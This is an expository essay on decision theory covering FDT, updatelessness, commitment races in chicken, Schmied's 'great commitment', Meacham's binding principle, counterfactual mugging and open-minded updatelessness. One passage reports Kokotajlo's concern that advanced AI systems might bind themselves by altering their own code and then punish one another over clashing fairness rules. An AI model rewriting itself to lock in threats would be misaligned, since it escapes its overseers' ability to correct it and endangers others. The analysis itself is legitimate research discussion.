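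Sometimes an agent can't commit early enough to benefit. In another of Demski's examples, a creator runs an agent only if it is predictable that she will plant flowers, which she would rather not do but prefers to never existing. If her starting information already implies that she exists, she knows this before she chooses any policy, and planting seems to gain her nothing. She couldn't have committed any earlier, so commitment has no advantage over FDT here. In Drescher's problem the advantage may be very large, because an agent who commits to one box before she runs the predictor's program gets $999,000 more than one who runs it first and treats the result as settled.

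Richard Ngo suggested letting an even earlier stage of reasoning decide how the later stages should choose. Martín Soto replied that this can help in particular cases but doesn't remove the trade-off, because the earliest stage then makes the silly decisions. He considers the general problem unsolvable because the agent can't know which information to avoid until she has thought about it for a long time, unless she happened to start with the right beliefs.

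*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises a related difficulty for updateless decision theory, which requires the agent's earlier self to foresee every possible situation. Real agents think of new possibilities as they go along. A list of policies drawn up after a minute will leave out some that the agent would think of after a year, possibly including the best one.

Choosing a policy early can also fail in problems where timing isn't the difficulty. In the Troll Bridge problem, a troll blows up a bridge whenever the agent crosses it as one of the random experiments she learns from. Demski sketches a proof that an agent who chooses policies early will eventually refuse to cross, no matter how slowly she increases the time she allows for choosing. He had not checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted that it worked in a comment on Demski's post.

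Demski's most awkward conclusion for FDT is that an agent inside a decision problem has no single correct graph of what depends on what. Someone outside the problem can swap one agent for another and see what changes, but the agent herself can only go back to some early state of her own knowledge and ask what seemed to depend on what. Her answer varies with how much reasoning she had done by then. If Demski is right, FDT needs a graph that doesn't exist until someone stipulates how much the agent has worked out.

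### Two agents who predict each other

The predictor in these games gains nothing from the boxes. When both sides want something, each can try to make the other treat its choice as settled. Suppose Ana and Ben drive straight at each other in a game of chicken. The table gives Ana's payoff first.

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ana swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Ana goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

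If Ana knows that Ben will go straight, she swerves, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. Ben can make sure she swerves by throwing his steering wheel out of the window where she can see it. If they would otherwise both have swerved, he gains 1 and she loses 1. Ana can do the same to him if she is quicker. But if both throw out their wheels before either sees the other do it, they crash.

The risk can still seem worth taking. Suppose Ana expects Ben to commit first if she waits, which would leave her with −1. If she commits now, Ben may be committing at the same moment, with probability r. Her expected payoff from committing is then (1 − r) − 10r = 1 − 11r, which is better than −1 if r is below 2/11, or about 18%. Ben can make the same calculation. If both of them think r is 10%, each expects −0.1 from committing and −1 from waiting, so both commit and each loses 10.

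Two exact copies who followed FDT would avoid this. If each went straight with probability s, using separate random draws, each one's average payoff would be s(1 − s) − s(1 − s) − 10s² = −10s², so both would always swerve. The race is between agents whose reasoning differs too much for either to treat the other's choice as her own.

If Ana and Ben can predict each other, they can commit without throwing away their steering wheels. If Ben foresees that Ana will model him and then choose her best response, he can decide to go straight without thinking about her any further. Ana works this out, treats it as settled and swerves. Her extra reasoning makes her lose the game, just as it left the agent who simulated the predictor worse off.

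Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, generalises from cases like these. He uses "consequentialists" for agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore, for example, whether someone maliciously put them in their predicament. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats. Such agents want to commit before the others do, even though they would all benefit from learning more first. Here "before" refers to the order in which they learn about one another, which need not match the clock.

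Derek Parfit described a contest of this sort in 1984. Two people who can't deceive each other share an island, and one of them becomes someone who always carries out threats. He has a bomb and uses it to enslave the other. The slave can free himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, but Parfit points out that this is possible only because the master foolishly forgot to threaten him against making that change.

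Kokotajlo is mainly worried about advanced AI systems, which could bind themselves by altering their own code. In his example, two of them separately resolve to punish bullies and later discover that they define bullying differently. One objects to demands above the Nash bargaining solution, the other to demands above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard formulas for fair division, but they can give different results even in simple cases. Suppose two parties can share $10, but the second has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains and gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes their gains proportional to the most each could get, so the first receives $6.67 and the second $3.33. If the first party asks for $6.67 in good faith, a second party committed to the Nash solution will punish it.

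### Refusing to give in

Under FDT, whether Ana should swerve once Ben has committed depends on why he committed. If he would have gone straight whatever her policy was, she should swerve. If he committed only because he expected her to swerve, a policy of going straight if he commits would probably have deterred him, as a policy of refusing to pay deters most blackmailers. Suppose he would still commit with probability e against that policy, and that otherwise both would swerve. The policy is then worth −10e, while a policy of giving in is worth −1, so refusing to give in is better if e is below 10%. But Ben can reason the same way about Ana, and if both refuse to give in, they will crash.

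Yudkowsky, replying to Kokotajlo, proposes a milder form of resistance. Suppose he and another person can share $10, and he thinks $5 each is fair. If the other person demands $6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing otherwise, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then gets slightly less than $5 on average, which is no better than they would have done by asking for half. Making the demand before Yudkowsky has chosen his policy doesn't help.

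In chicken, Ana can apply this rule by swerving with a probability just below 10/11 when Ben has committed. Committing then earns him slightly less on average than the 0 he would get if both swerved. If he commits anyway, she loses about 1.8 on average, compared with 1 if she always swerved and 10 if she never did.

The rule deters only people who respond to it. Soto objected that the other player could use the same trick one level up, punishing Ana for her idea of fairness until she was better off adopting his. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently intelligent agents wouldn't reward each other for being one level more sophisticated, and that he would refuse an opponent who tried it. Soto granted that such agents could behave this way but saw no reason to expect that most would, since their behaviour depends on what they believed early on. Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, has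 thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general theory. His assessment seems fair, because the answer assumes a fair share that both players recognise, and even two standard formulas gave different answers in the $10 example above.

Another reader pointed out that throwing out the steering wheel is useless unless the other driver sees it. If Ben visibly puts on a blindfold, Ana gains nothing by committing. Kokotajlo replied that drivers may also misjudge who is wearing a blindfold, and that the point matters less when agents learn about each other by reasoning. The reader answered that an agent can still refuse to simulate the other. But it has to adopt that policy before it knows much about the other agent.

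### Whether refusing to update helps

An updateless agent keeps to the policy that seemed best before she learned anything, so nobody can change what she does by committing first. Kokotajlo thinks being updateless makes the race to commit worse, because becoming updateless is "like making a bunch of commitments all at once". He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to it.

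In 2024, Soto argued at greater length that updatelessness doesn't remove the difficulty, because an updateless agent's starting beliefs may be badly wrong about the other agents. Suppose Ana initially thinks there is a 90% chance that Ben will model her and yield to a fixed policy, and a 10% chance that he is as stubborn as she is. If she expects him to exploit any policy of yielding, going straight whatever she learns is worth −0.1 to her and yielding is worth −1. She adopts the stubborn policy and later discovers that Ben has adopted it too. Ana keeps going and loses 10, whereas an agent who updated would yield and lose 1.

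This doesn't contradict the argument that no commitment beats FDT. Ana and Ben each chose the policy with the highest expected value according to their own starting beliefs, so no other commitment would have looked better to either of them at the time. The argument compares one agent's policies using that agent's probabilities, so it can't guarantee that two agents with different probabilities will avoid a result that both dread.

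Kokotajlo has since suggested that an agent could keep learning about most things but put off thinking in detail about what hostile agents might do until she has found a good way to bargain. This is Demski's early choice restricted to one subject, and it requires her to recognise dangerous thoughts before she has had them. With a compulsory delay before commitments take effect, drivers who learned during the delay that both had committed could still withdraw. That would help in some cases, although the drivers might then race to be the one who doesn't withdraw.

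Another approach is to reduce the harm done when agents fail to coordinate. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves nobody worse off and makes at least some outcomes better, however the players would originally have played. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, published an agenda for studying such changes in April 2026. In chicken, Ana and Ben could fit bumpers so that each would lose 2 in a crash instead of 10. But if they took the smaller loss into account, committing would be worth 1 − 3r, and each would prefer it to waiting whenever r was below 2/3, instead of only when r was below 2/11. They are sure to benefit from the bumpers only if both keep choosing as though they would lose 10 in a crash, and each can check that the other is doing so.

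## One commitment to every policy one would have wanted

An agent can commit to a particular act only in a game she foresees. Someone who has never imagined being stranded in a desert can't resolve beforehand to pay the driver, and someone who expects many predictors would need a separate commitment for each. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, Schmied proposes that the agent instead make a single commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to.

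### The great commitment

Schmied begins with a simple case of blackmail in which a near-perfect predictor threatens to publish an embarrassing fact about the agent unless she pays him $100. He makes the threat only if he expects her to pay. If publication would cost her $1,000, she gains by committing to refuse before he predicts, as long as the chance that he threatens her anyway is below 10%.

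Schmied calls the general version of this step the "great commitment". He thinks it is good by definition, because it binds the agent only to what it would have been good to commit to. He uses "commitment theory" to mean working out which situations the commitment covers and what it requires in each. An agent who has made the commitment pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, even though, as Schmied describes it, she thinks at the cash machine that paying is obviously irrational. She also takes Left in Bomb*.

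These are FDT's recommendations, but Schmied doesn't say that the acts are rational. He suggests that decision theory studies which choices are rational, and commitment theory studies "how, precisely, we should force our future selves to be irrational". A causal decision theorist can therefore accept the advice and still believe that two-boxing is the rational act. Schwarz is already close to this position, since he agrees that an agent should bind herself to one-boxing if she can before the prediction.

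Wei Dai objected in the comments that this gives up too much. He considers the meaning of "rational" more important than making FDT's advice easy to accept, and he wouldn't concede that agents should make their future selves irrational until he had ruled out a theory on which they can be rational at all times. Schmied answered that starting with smaller claims can help a conversation, and that one could equally say that rationality has two facets. Schmied doesn't hold the view himself. He thinks a full justification for taking Left has to include claims about metaphysics, such as whether alternative realities exist.

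Another reader argued that uncertainty about decision theory would save the agent from the bomb. Suppose she values her life at $1,000,000, Right costs $100, and she gives probability c to the view that she should go by what she can see. On that view, taking Left costs her $999,900 more than taking Right, while according to FDT, taking Right costs her $100 more than taking Left. If she weighs the two losses by their probabilities, she takes Right unless c is below 1 in 10,000. But a predictor who forecasts her response to a bomb would foresee this and plant one. Before the prediction, CDT, EDT and FDT all favour committing to Left, so she has no conflict between them to weigh.

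The proposal also requires that people can bind themselves just by deciding to. Schmied compares this to deciding in the evening to get up early, which often works even if one doesn't feel like it in the morning. He admits that it is an empirical question whether anybody could keep the commitment in front of a real bomb. If the agent would break it there, an accurate predictor expects her to take Right, so making the commitment gains her nothing in that game.

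### Extra options and extra willpower

Philosophers call such commitments "binding". Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two meanings of the word. An agent may have extra options, such as a device that takes her straight to the result of a plan, or she may have extra willpower, so that she carries out whatever she plans. Willpower alone doesn't help someone who continues to follow CDT or EDT. If her plan agrees with the theory at every step, she would have acted that way anyway, and if it doesn't, she stops following the theory when she carries it out. The great commitment relies on willpower, so keeping it requires abandoning CDT or EDT for some choices. Schmied accepts this and tells readers who have made the commitment that they are now, for all practical purposes, FDT agents.

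Binding oneself can be valuable even when nobody predicts anything. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that the offers end within an hour. She may keep what she takes, but she must leave the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces. In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10. Whatever she does with the other pieces, taking any particular piece gives her more apple and can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. If she believes that her present choice doesn't influence later ones, she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to take only the first 100, she would get almost 1.

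Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve is rational at every step and suffers only because she can't bind herself. They compare her to infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. An adviser who thinks the others are like him could treat his refusal as evidence that they refuse too, but Arntzenius and colleagues reject this reasoning because they are causal decision theorists. An agent using the policy form of FDT would compare whole policies for all the pieces and stop taking pieces at some point. She has no best place to stop, just as she had no best mixture in Newcomb's problem, but taking any finite number of pieces keeps her in the Garden.

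Meacham draws a general claim from their defence, that a bad result is no mark against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He calls this the Binding Principle. It helps EDT more than CDT, because EDT agents do badly both with transparent boxes and in a betting game that Meacham takes from later work by Arntzenius. In the game, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. Whichever she is told, an EDT agent bets on the Red Sox, because that bet pays more if she wins and loses less if she loses. She expects to lose $7 over the ten games, while a CDT agent always bets on the Yankees and expects to gain $7.

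An EDT agent who could bind herself before hearing any announcements would also back the Yankees, and one who could bind herself before seeing the boxes would one-box. Both failures are therefore excusable under the Binding Principle. A CDT agent in Newcomb's problem has no such excuse if the predictor made his forecast before she was born, because by her standards she can't then commit early enough. This is awkward for defenders of CDT who rely on the principle.

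Meacham rejects the principle. An agent with extra options faces a different decision problem, and it is no defence of a theory to say that its followers would have done well in some other situation. He would excuse a bad result if no theory could avoid it without binding, but some theories can. His own example is cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. It gives each comprehensive strategy s, which is a policy covering every decision problem she might face, the value

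CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) · iu(w),

where the sum runs over the possible worlds w. Here iu(w) is how much she initially valued the world w, and ic(w : s) is her initial probability for w given that she follows s. This probability can be causal or evidential. She then performs whatever act the best strategy prescribes for her present situation, which takes no willpower and no earlier planning.

The value is again V, now calculated with the agent's initial probabilities. Meacham doubts that these should be the first beliefs she ever had, since those seem no less arbitrary than her last ones. He prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence. He defends using initial rather than current probabilities on the grounds that giving intuitively correct advice supports a theory. By that standard, the Bomb problem counts against cohesive decision theory, which recommends Left if the predictor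 forecasts her response to a bomb. Schmied considers Meacham's theory the academic theory closest to FDT, and objects mainly that burning to death counts as rational under it.

### Theories that leave a commitment unused

We can test whether a theory needs commitments without relying on FDT, which remains ill-defined as long as nobody can say in general what depends on an agent's decision procedure. The test gives the agent in a decision problem the option of committing beforehand, then ranks all the resulting policies by the theory's own standards. The theory is precommitment-stable in that problem if at least one of the top-ranked policies uses no commitment.

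CDT is stable if committing has no causal effect except to fix the agent's later acts. In Newcomb's problem, an early commitment also changes the forecast, so CDT ranks committing to one-box above every policy without a commitment. EDT is stable if the probability of each course of events depends only on what the agent does in it, not on what she would have done after observing something else. Newcomb's problem with an opaque box meets this condition because she observes nothing before choosing. The version with transparent boxes doesn't, because the chance that she finds an empty box can depend on how she would respond to a full one.

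The letter about termites fails the condition too. The predictor writes only if either the house is sound and the owner will pay $1,000, or it has termites and she won't pay. Decision theorists therefore call the case XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or". Suppose the chance of termites is 1% and they do $1,000,000 of damage.

| Owner's policy | House is sound (99%) | House has termites (1%) | Expected loss |
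|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if a letter comes | Letter comes; she loses $1,000 | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if a letter comes | No letter; she loses nothing | Letter comes; she loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Her policy determines only whether she receives the letter when the house is sound or when it isn't. A policy of paying adds $990 (99% of $1,000) to her expected loss, so an EDT agent who foresees the letter would pay up to that amount to be bound to refuse. Without that commitment, she pays when the letter arrives, because she compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000. CDT and FDT agents refuse with or without a commitment.

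A commenter on Schmied's post noted that the commitment only has to come before the letter, not before the termites, because until the letter arrives the owner doesn't know whether the house has them. Whether a commitment comes early enough therefore depends on what the agent has already learned under EDT, and on what the commitment can still affect under CDT.

The test misses one reason for wanting a commitment, because it ranks whole policies without checking whether the agent will follow them. Meacham discusses a man who stands halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each, with five hours left until nightfall. Death waits in one of the cities, which was chosen weeks ago based on a reliable forecast of where the man would go. If he is still outside at night, jackals will eat him, which would be worse. As he walks towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is there,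 so under CDT he turns back, and the same thing happens on the way to Damascus. He wastes four hours in the desert before hurrying to the nearer city. A policy of walking straight to either city would serve him equally well with or without a commitment, so CDT passes the test here. But he chooses step by step and won't follow that policy unless something binds him to it.

Some agents want to be bound for reasons that don't come from a flaw in any theory. Meacham sets aside agents who expect to forget what they know, change their values or depart from their theory, such as an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at the bar but expects to start drinking there.

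### Paying after the coin has landed

The argument that no commitment beats FDT assumes that the agent uses the same probabilities when she acts as when she would have committed. Counterfactual mugging shows what happens when they differ. A predictor asks the agent for $100 if a fair coin lands tails. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000 if he expects she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 if his predictions are always right. If he has a 1% chance of being wrong about what she would do on tails, paying is worth $4,900 and refusing is worth $50. Paying remains better until that chance reaches 49.5%.

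An agent who commits before the toss to paying gets the $4,950 on average. So does an FDT agent who keeps her probabilities from before the toss, because she still gives heads a probability of one half when the predictor asks for the money. But an FDT agent who first updates P, her starting probabilities, on "tails" gives heads a probability of zero. Paying can then only cost her $100, so she refuses. An accurate predictor foresees this and gives her nothing on heads. An early commitment therefore earns $4,950 more per game, on average, than any version of FDT that updates on the coin first.

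The general argument survives because its assumption fails here, but it no longer applies to everything called FDT. The published formula accepts any P, but MacDermott and colleagues define FDT as not conditioning on what the agent has observed, which excludes the version that updates. Schmied says that many people think of FDT as updating here, and he counts commitment theory's recommendation to pay as a small advantage of that theory.

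Before the toss, CDT and EDT agents would also commit to paying. Both would still commit if the coin had landed but they hadn't seen it, as long as the predictor hadn't yet made his forecast. Once he has made it, a CDT agent has no reason to commit. An EDT agent still has a reason if the predictor is good at foreseeing late commitments, because committing is evidence that he expects her to pay. Neither agent will commit after seeing tails.

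### Global CDT and the date of evaluation

MacAskill's global CDT, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, evaluates acts, characters and rules separately, so it too can approve of a disposition without approving of every act the disposition leads to. MacAskill denies that this makes anything both rational and irrational, because he calls the act irrational and the disposition rational.

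Schmied has two objections to global CDT. First, it gives separate verdicts on acts, rules, characters and so on, whereas he would like to keep the insight behind FDT as a single idea, "act as you would have committed to act". Second, he argues that global CDT fails in counterfactual mugging if the coin is deterministic, meaning that physics had settled all along that it would land tails. Heads was then never a real possibility, and a theory that updates gives it no weight once the agent knows the result, even if the theory evaluates dispositions instead of acts.

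This second objection applies only to an agent who considers the matter too late. Before she knows the result, she gives heads a probability of one half even if the outcome is already physically determined, and under global CDT she should become someone who pays. MacAskill himself makes the advice depend on what the adviser knows. If long-dead predictors had filled opaque boxes, he would hope that his child followed EDT or FDT if he didn't know what was inside, but CDT if he knew and she didn't.

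Schmied answers that nobody can form a disposition in advance for every situation, so people will often consider a situation only when it is too late to form one. The great commitment covers unforeseen cases because the agent works out afterwards which policy she would have wanted. But being ready to do that is itself a disposition, and someone who accepts global CDT could adopt it for its good effects. That person and Schmied would then act alike, and both would say that paying is irrational once the coin has landed tails.

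### What the great commitment leaves out

Schmied's claim that the great commitment is good by definition holds only if the agent judges it by her probabilities at the time she makes it. Suppose she sees the coin land tails on Monday, makes the great commitment on Tuesday, and meets the predictor on Wednesday. On Sunday, she would have wanted to be bound to pay, but by Tuesday she knows paying will cost $100 and earn nothing. If the commitment includes paying, she expects to lose by making it. If it doesn't, she refuses to pay on Wednesday, while an FDT agent who uses her Sunday probabilities pays.

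The commitment also differs from FDT in how it handles forecasts that somebody made before Tuesday without telling her. What she commits to do in these cases depends on whether she judges commitments by their causal effects or as evidence, which Schmied treats as a separate question from whether to update. The table compares her choices when she commits after the forecast was made in Newcomb's problem, or after she saw the coin in counterfactual mugging. It assumes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem modelled her reasoning well enough to foresee the commitment.

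| How the agent chooses | Newcomb's problem, forecast already made | Counterfactual mugging, tails already seen |
|---|---|---|
| Great commitment, judged by CDT | Takes both boxes | Refuses |
| Great commitment, judged by EDT | Takes one box | Refuses |
| FDT, updating on what she has seen | Takes one box | Refuses |
| FDT, with probabilities from before the toss | Takes one box | Pays |

An agent who judges the great commitment by CDT becomes Son of CDT, which earns far less than FDT when an accurate forecast was made before the commitment. Schmied thinks people can ignore this gap, because nobody has modelled them closely enough to distinguish someone who will later make the great commitment from someone who will adopt FDT. If a predictor can't tell the two apart, it treats them the same, and the one who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more. But the predictor has to distinguish them only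 slightly for the FDT agent to do better on average. Schmied is probably right about most people, but his assumption is less safe for a computer program, because others can keep and study its old code.

Schmied at first made an exception for people too, in cases where they might cooperate with similar agents in distant parts of the universe. He withdrew it after a commenter questioned whether an earlier commitment was needed, since the case resembles a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Another commenter thought going back further could still matter in that case, because an agent who set aside everything she had learned might no longer have reason to think her values were common in the universe. She might then give more weight to other values.

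### Commitments made in ignorance

Going back to before the toss helps in counterfactual mugging because the agent then lacks only one piece of information, the result. If she goes back much further, she also loses information she needs. New information is harmless if her policy already provides for it, as in "pay, unless I learn that he is a fraud". Committing early is dangerous if her beliefs at the time were badly wrong or if there were possibilities she hadn't thought of.

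Suppose an agent has committed to paying on tails. She later realises that the man asking for $100 might be a different kind of predictor, who on heads takes $10,000 from anyone he expects would have paid. Let u be the probability she should have given this before the toss. The policy of paying was then worth

0.5 × [(1 − u) × $10,000 − u × $10,000 − $100] = $4,950 − $10,000u.

If u is 0.1, the policy still had an expected value of $3,950. If u is 0.6, it had an expected loss of $1,050, and she should never have made the commitment. In both cases, an agent who can't revise the commitment pays, while one who updates on the coin refuses.

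In *Open-minded updatelessness* (July 2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose a theory that avoids both mistakes. An open-minded agent who becomes aware of a new possibility revises her starting probabilities to include it, then reconsiders which policy is best. She still doesn't update on the toss, so she pays if u is 0.1 and refuses if it is 0.6. The theory is meant for agents who may come under pressure to commit before they know much. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on the idea, *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, says updateless decision theory works well for well-defined problems that had a high probability from the start, but in some senses doesn't learn.

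*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) opens with a counterfactual mugging in which the predictor repeatedly asks for payment after a single coin toss. With the sums used here, an agent who pays a hundred times loses $10,000, even though she has known since the first request that the coin landed tails. Her policy had an expected value of $495,000 before the toss. Someone who finds a single payment reasonable may well start to doubt the policy by the hundredth, although the calculation behind each payment is the same.

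Schmied doubts that open-minded updatelessness will work. One difficulty is choosing u, the probability the agent should have given the second kind of predictor before the toss. She has to estimate it after seeing tails, while someone is asking her for money. If what she has seen influences the estimate, she has partly updated. She can also save $100 by persuading herself that u is above 0.495. The predictor then has to forecast how she will revise her probabilities as well as what she would do with them, and if he expects her to find an excuse not to pay, he gives her nothing on heads.

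Soto raises a broader objection in a reply under his own post, *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. He agrees that an agent should be updateless if it only wants the highest expected value according to its starting probabilities. But he thinks such agents probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they may be stuck with bad starting beliefs and fail to coordinate with one another more often.

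Schmied's post invites readers to make the great commitment on the count of three and work out the details later. One reader reported starting to try while also feeling strongly that it would be extremely stupid to do so without thinking it through. Leaving the details open reduces the risk, since the agent can still reject an interpretation that turns out badly. But then she hasn't fixed her policy for the cases left open, and her gains from a predictor there depend on how he expects her to settle the details when those cases arise.
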